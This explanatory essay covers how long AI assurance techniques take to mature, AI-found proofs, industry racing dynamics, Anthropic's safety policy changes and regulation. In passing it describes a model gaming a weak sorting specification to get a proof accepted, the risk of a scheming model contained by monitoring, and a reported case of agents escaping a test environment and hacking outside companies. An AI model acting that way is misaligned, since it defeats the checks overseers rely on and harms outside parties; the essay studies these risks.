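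The research programmes set nearer dates, but for smaller goals. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme ends in late 2027 and aims at demonstrations. EUROCAE lists its follow-on reports on machine learning for mid-2027, but a published report is still far from routine practice. Dalrymple's figure of 15 years, from his 2024 plan for ARIA, estimates how long AI developers might agree to wait for safeguarded systems, not how long the work will take. If they did wait until 2039, techniques that started in 2017 would be ready five years early at the average pace in the table, while those that started in 2024 would be two years late.

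### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

These figures all date from when people did the research. AI can now do some of it, most clearly when the result is a proof.

On November 6, 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns polynomials that take a string of bits and give a number between 0 and 1. If the result varies enough from one string to another, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it, however long the string is. The size of that influence depends on the polynomial's degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had shown that the conjecture, if true, would rule out exponential quantum speed-ups for yes-or-no questions about random data.

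According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a research system running a non-public Anthropic model found the proof. Swayne reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that it did so on the third day of a run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls writing in 2019 about an earlier attempt that turned out to be wrong. PSI also published a complete version of the new proof for Lean, a proof assistant, and a proof that Lean has checked does not carry the risk of such an error.

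People can accept such a proof without trusting the model because checking is much simpler than finding. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. Call the numbers 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers.
2. Their sum is 2m + 2n.
3. That equals 2(m + n).
4. So the sum is twice a whole number, and is therefore even.

A checker compares each step with a fixed list of rules. Step 3 follows from the rule for taking out a common factor. If the author had written 2mn instead, no rule would have allowed it, and the checker would have rejected the proof. The result would be the same whether the author was a professor, a language model or a program that guesses at random.

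A sound proof checker matters more for AI authors than for human ones because an AI can make many more attempts. Suppose a human reviewer wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad proofs. A model that submits 100 bad proofs then has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. With a sound checker, the chance is zero however many it submits, and each failed attempt uses only computing time.

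More famous problems were solved later in November. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, lists the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the P versus NP problem that concerns formulas instead of programs. OpenAI also settled how quickly the minimum number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. It grows roughly as n to the power 9/4. Researchers had worked on that question since the late 1960s, when Floyd and Hoare were writing their papers on program proof.

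These results leave little doubt that AI can find very hard proofs when somebody has stated exactly what to prove. Proofs about programs are usually shallower, though they can be very long. They also depend on accurate mathematical descriptions of programming languages and processors, which specialists have already written for some systems.

### Will proof become ordinary?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. The seL4 proof took about half a person-day per line of code, and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. For most software, bugs are expected to cost less than verification would, and many of those costs fall on users rather than developers. Verification would become cheaper relative to bugs if AI wrote the proofs.

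Kleppmann adds that AI makes proof more necessary as well as easier. Programmers now have to review large amounts of AI-written code, and he would rather have the model prove that its code is correct. If the model makes up an invalid proof, it does little harm, because the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

Willison (2025) cites some early evidence for this, a March 2025 study by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. JetBrains got promising results when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Dafny, Nagini and Verus, three systems for writing programs together with their proofs. That model is now several generations old, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The mathematical results of November 2026 are stronger evidence that current models can find proofs, but they do not show whether the models can handle a large program with an untidy specification.

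Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification. The seL4 project gives a rough idea of how much work would remain if AI did all 23,000 person-years of proof for a program of ten million lines. The seL4 specification was more than half as long as the program, so a full specification at the same ratio would have about 5.6 million lines. A person checking 100 lines an hour would need about 33 working years to read it. That is a tiny fraction of 23,000, but it is still a large job, and it needs people who understand what the program is for.

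Short specifications can be wrong too. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that no item in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an AI could prove that it does, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A person writing the program would have sorted the list anyway, because people know what sorting means, but a model that has learned to get its proofs accepted might return the empty list.

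Kleppmann thinks AI could also help by translating between ordinary language and formal specifications, and that the risk of losing subtle points is manageable. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, is more cautious. An engineer's approval of a specification is a record, not proof that the specification is right. Tan cites research showing that both experts and beginners trust automated advice too readily, and that training alone does not fix this. An engineer who approves hundreds of AI-written specifications may stop reading them closely.

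Forecasts about proof have been too optimistic before. In an older Military Aerospace article, *Mathematical proof techniques automated requirements tracing lead trends in software verification tools*, an industry specialist named Dewar expected the technology to mature within five years. Kleppmann has a better reason for optimism, because the cost of writing proofs is falling. He suspects that culture, rather than cost, will soon limit the use of proof, because engineers will take time to realise that it has become practical.

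### What AI speeds up

AI most clearly speeds up finding proofs, but it also speeds up writing tools. Claude Code wrote the neural-network verifier Vibecheck in two months, and Vibecheck beat some tools that teams of researchers had spent years on. Better verifiers should also help researchers prove properties of larger neural networks, since proofs have so far been limited to networks much smaller than those in use.

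Tan tested AI on the conventional engineering task of analysing a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. For each of the 17 parts of the work, Tan decided whether to use AI and how to check the result. An AI model wrote a program that generated the spar's geometry, which passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Tan left the stress calculation to established software, which divides the spar into small pieces. Engineers normally repeat such a calculation with smaller pieces until the answer stops changing.

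The calculated stresses looked safe, but there was not enough evidence that they had stopped changing, so Tan's rules did not allow an automatic pass and an engineer had to judge them. Automatic checks were enough to accept the model's work on the geometry. Tan designed and ran this single case, and does not claim that it shows a gain in productivity.

### What still takes years

Agreeing on a specification takes time because people disagree about what it should require as well as how to word it. An AI can draft ten versions of a rule for how a car should treat a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, but somebody must still decide how much traffic delay to accept in return for more safety, and the people affected may disagree.

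The 3/T rule requires the same number of hours of field operation however intelligent a system's designers are. A larger fleet can collect those hours sooner, but a hundred cars in the same city all drive through the same winter, and the company has to wait a year for the next one. Simulation can fill part of the gap if it resembles the real world closely enough, but engineers need real driving to establish that it does.

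Standards need agreement between companies and regulators with different interests. AI could draft answers to the roughly 1,800 comments on ED-324 in a day or so, but the committee's members would still have to accept them. The Impact Project found that ideas in middleware did not spread widely without such agreements, so setting standards is part of the work of getting a technique adopted.

People also have to learn new techniques. Redwine and Riddle wrote that a technique will not spread without training that includes plenty of examples, managers who are committed to it, and users who have heard that it worked for others. Wolf reports that middleware was transferred most successfully when people moved between research and industry, and that almost every successful idea could be traced to a doctoral thesis. AI may reduce the number of people who need to write proofs, but a regulator will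 still need staff who can tell whether the company has proved the right thing.

These limits restrict how much time AI can save. Of the average 17 years, research and development took 9.5 and becoming widely available took 7.5. If AI made research and development ten times faster and changed nothing else, that stage would take about one year and the total would be about 8.5. A technique started at the end of 2026 would be widely available in mid-2035 instead of at the end of 2043. Making research and development a hundred times faster would save less than another year.

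The wait can be shorter than 7.5 years. Redwine and Riddle found that a technique could spread almost at once when people badly needed it, and that contracts could require its use. But Pfleeger warns against forcing adoption before the evidence exists. Britain's Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence of how much they helped. A mandate can get engineers to use a method sooner without speeding up the work of finding out whether it helps.

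### The models are changing faster too

AI also speeds up the development of the systems that need assurance. The most detailed outside study of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025.

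METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

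Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI is also best at the parts of assurance that have them, such as proofs. So models and proof tools may improve quickly while specifications, field experience and standards lag behind.

Suppose a full assessment of a model takes 12 months and its developer releases a new model every 6 months. When the assessment ends, the developer is two models ahead. If the developer starts releasing a model every 3 months and AI halves the whole assessment to 6 months, the assessors will still be two models behind. But if 6 of the original 12 months are spent gaining field experience and reaching agreement between people, AI can shorten only the other 6. Halving those would bring the assessment down to 9 months, leaving the assessors three models behind.

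This matters much less for a component that its maker can leave unchanged. An aircraft manufacturer could keep the same runway-detection network for years while evidence about it built up, as line 14 kept its software. Developers keep replacing general-purpose models, however, and those models also lack a specification.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, calculates that if each improvement in AI sped up the next, a "naive extrapolation" would lead to superintelligence within a year. A trend on well-defined tasks may not extend that far, and progress could meet obstacles that METR did not find. But if the extrapolation were even roughly right, a technique that needed 8.5 years would come far too late, and developers would have to rely on the assurance methods they already have.

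## Competition among AI companies and the time left for safety work

AI developers could leave more time for assurance by slowing down, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a mathematical model of this problem.

### A race between two teams

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

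Suppose two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Each values its own success at 1 and a disaster or the other team's success at 0. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster.

But either team can do better by cutting safety a little. If its rival stays at 1, a team does best with a safety level of about 0.82. It then wins two races in three, and its chance of winning safely rises from 50 to 54 percent. The rival's best reply is 0.70, the best reply to that is 0.62, and so on down to 0.5, where the cuts stop. Cutting another 0.01 from there would raise a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point, but its chance of winning safely by only half a point, because half of all wins end in disaster. The cut would also raise the risk of disaster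 by one percentage point in the half of races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by the same half point.

Each team still wins half the races, but its chance of winning safely has fallen from 50 to 25 percent. Neither team can improve its position by taking more care if the other does not.

With *n* teams and capabilities between 0 and μ, the safety level when nobody knows any capabilities is

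s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

Here *e* is the teams' "enmity", and each team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When μ is 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster.

| Teams | Value of a rival's success | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
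| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows.

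Adding teams increases the risk, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, extra teams can reduce the risk. With capabilities of up to 5 and a rival's success worth 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

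### Is AI development really such a race?

These percentages depend on made-up inputs, so they are not estimates of the real danger. The model also assumes a single race with a finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI companies may instead be competing to stay ahead indefinitely. They add that companies that enter a market late often do better because they can learn from the first. If being first is worth less, companies have less reason to cut safety work to get there.

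The model also treats a disaster as equally bad for every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. An accident that mainly hurt the company responsible would give that company more reason to be careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a shared disaster, however severe, need not deter everyone from rushing ahead, because the fear of coming second can cancel the value of waiting. Boeing faced a similar choice with the 737 MAX, when it was certain to lose orders if it waited and a crash seemed remote.

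*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing doesn't serve the racer, because it makes opponents more likely to race too and because people may overestimate the winner's gains. This objection is strongest where rivals can see and copy each other's restraint. Armstrong and colleagues also thought people could reduce enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

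Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, but they do not usually abandon safety to get there. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market make companies pay for their failures. Together these forces raise the lowest level of safety at which a company can compete.

The same forces could make safety profitable in AI, but Askell and colleagues thought they looked weaker there. Customers cannot judge a model's safety, and regulators and developers have trouble measuring it. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product.

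Liability is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $10 billion, but the company's is $1 billion. Spending $3 billion to remove the risk would therefore be a bad investment for the company, even though the public would benefit by more than that amount.

They added that if AI advanced very quickly, lawsuits and lost sales would come too late, and checks before release would work better.

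### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best test of these ideas so far is a promise Anthropic made in September 2023. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

At first, competition seemed to improve safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic built better classifiers to meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, and put that standard into effect in May 2025. California and New York later required large developers to publish safety frameworks of this kind.

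On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous evidence.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on safety and now gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
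- **Safeguards no company can build alone.** A report by the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of protection against theft of a model as "currently not possible".

Competition also contributed to Anthropic's decision to give up the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore acted because it expected such a race, before one had forced it to choose.

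The July policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If the company has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it matches them. The first commitment resembles how the strongest team behaves in the model of competing teams when every team knows the others' capabilities. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

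In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree on a remedy.

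This criticism shows that an AI company can damage its reputation by breaking a promise. Rivals that never made such a promise don't face that risk, so concern for reputation may discourage companies from making commitments as well as from abandoning them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks reputation does more good than this suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. This effect is plausible for practices that are a small burden compared with losing good researchers. A pause of several years would be a far greater burden.

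### Proposals to slow down together

If no company will slow down alone, the companies could agree to slow down together. On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools such an agreement would need. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

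Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

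In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety also urged the companies to coordinate. In their letter, they called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026), so they evidently did not think their own laws were enough.

In his November essay, Amodei proposes federal legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states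 to build powerful AI first.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. The charge has some merit, because a rule that delays every company equally leaves the leader in front. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his first proposal in September. But Karpf agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained race is dangerous. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, which is a reason to have someone else write the rules.

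The charge is weaker if the main duties don't apply to small competitors. New York's law places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a federal law could do the same.

In September, Sacks argued that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability leaves developers free to try things that regulators might wrongly forbid, but Askell and colleagues expected it to fail if AI advanced quickly or caused a catastrophe.

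*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Other companies have at least endorsed the general aim. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI's leaders said developers should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. Companies give up little by making such statements unless a law requires them to wait.

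### What a company could do in 90 days

A 90-day wait would not give researchers time to develop a new method of assurance. The techniques that Redwine and Riddle studied took an average of 17 years to mature, about 69 times as long. AI's help might reduce that to 8.5 years, which is still about 34 times as long as the wait.

More time could let evaluators use the methods they have. METR's study of AI's effect on research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, or 77 days, so a similar study would fit into 90 days but not into 60. Google's trial of STPA, a hazard analysis method, took five months.

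Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of its own, 14 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has also delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is very weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish a delay.

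The proposed 90-day wait would also slow progress by less than 90 days, because it would restrict only one use of the new model and the company's staff could continue their research with older ones. The power to block the next step after the wait matters more. If nobody had that power, a company could wait 90 days and then go ahead whatever the evaluators had found.

### Greenblatt's case against relying on safety cases

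In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that companies would wait for strong evidence of safety. A high-assurance safety case, as he uses the term, might have to show that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, is below 0.25 percent. If, within four years, a company built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all work people can do remotely, he put the chance that the leading companies would succeed in making such safety cases at less than 20 percent.

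One obstacle is that the company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable states, which RAND considers currently impossible.

Another risk is that the model might be scheming. Greenblatt would put the chance of this at about 3 percent even if all the evidence turned out well, which he considers unlikely. The company would have to reduce the risk by a further factor of 13 to get below 0.25 percent. It could try to do this by restricting and monitoring the model so that even a scheming model could do little harm. But a tenfold reduction would leave a risk of 0.3 percent, and he sees perhaps a 40 percent chance that even this is infeasible at a price the company could bear.

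AI could speed up the work. Greenblatt optimistically imagines AI making research three times faster for one year and ten times faster for another, which would provide 2 + 9 = 11 extra years of research. He expects delays and other difficulties to waste about half of that, leaving roughly six. Added to the four calendar years, that makes about ten years of work, slightly less than the 11 years that the fastest technique in Redwine and Riddle's study took. Most of the extra work would be done by AI powerful enough to need a safety case itself.

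Greenblatt does not expect a company to pause until it succeeds, because the pause would last many years and destroy its ability to compete. He also thinks that a company more responsible than its rivals often should not pause, since it could use its AI to reduce the risks that the others create. But every company can use this argument, and Greenblatt expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way.

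A company might be able to meet a lower standard, such as showing that the risk is below 5 percent. Greenblatt agrees that this is more feasible, but doubts that it would change what companies do. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* also cites Lucas Texeira and colleagues, who think safety cases could help basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers work together. This is a good reason to write them, but it does not answer Greenblatt's claim that companies will go ahead without strong ones.

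Events since then mostly support him. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, for reasons similar to his. He predicted that companies would delay only briefly for safety, and a six-week delay fits that. But he also wrote that almost no company had publicly expressed much interest in coordinating, and that has changed. His probabilities are personal judgements, and they apply only if such powerful AI arrives by about the start of 2029.

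### Who demands evidence, and when

An aircraft maker must satisfy a regulator before it can sell an airliner. The table compares this requirement with the main sources of pressure on AI developers. Details of the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and details of the White House accord come from Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

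| Source of pressure | What it requires | Evidence before release? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No approval, only disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No approval, only disclosure |
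| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Independent audits every year, starting in 2028 | An outside check, but on a yearly schedule |
| White House accord, voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | An outside check, but no approval |
| Product liability | Compensation for harm | No, it applies after the harm |
| Insurance | Whatever the insurer asks for | Possibly, if a company needs cover before it can sell |

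Disclosure has some value, since outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. But the company writes the framework itself, and a weak one is easier to follow. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any developer above the law's $500 million threshold.

Illinois goes further by requiring an annual outside audit, but the audit may be out of date for much of the year if the company keeps releasing new models.

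Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to the White House's deadlines. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired auditors. Early audits may therefore have to rely on the companies' own standards.

Europe is strengthening liability with strict rules that start on December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. This could help most with frequent, traceable harms. It would help less with a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, or with harm that nobody could trace to one model.

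An insurer could ask for evidence before anything went wrong, because it would have to pay for the damage. But insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on these requests quickly, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from the leading developers. They also want public contracts to require audits, especially in health and defence. Governments would then be using their power as customers, as RATP did when it required proof for line 14. Insurance is also limited, since the worst disasters could bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer.

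The US government has already come closer to controlling releases than any of these laws. Axios reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades, pushed the Trump administration into "an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper" in April 2026. A government in that role can demand evidence before release, but unless it publishes a standard like DO-178, developers cannot plan their evidence years ahead the way aircraft makers do.
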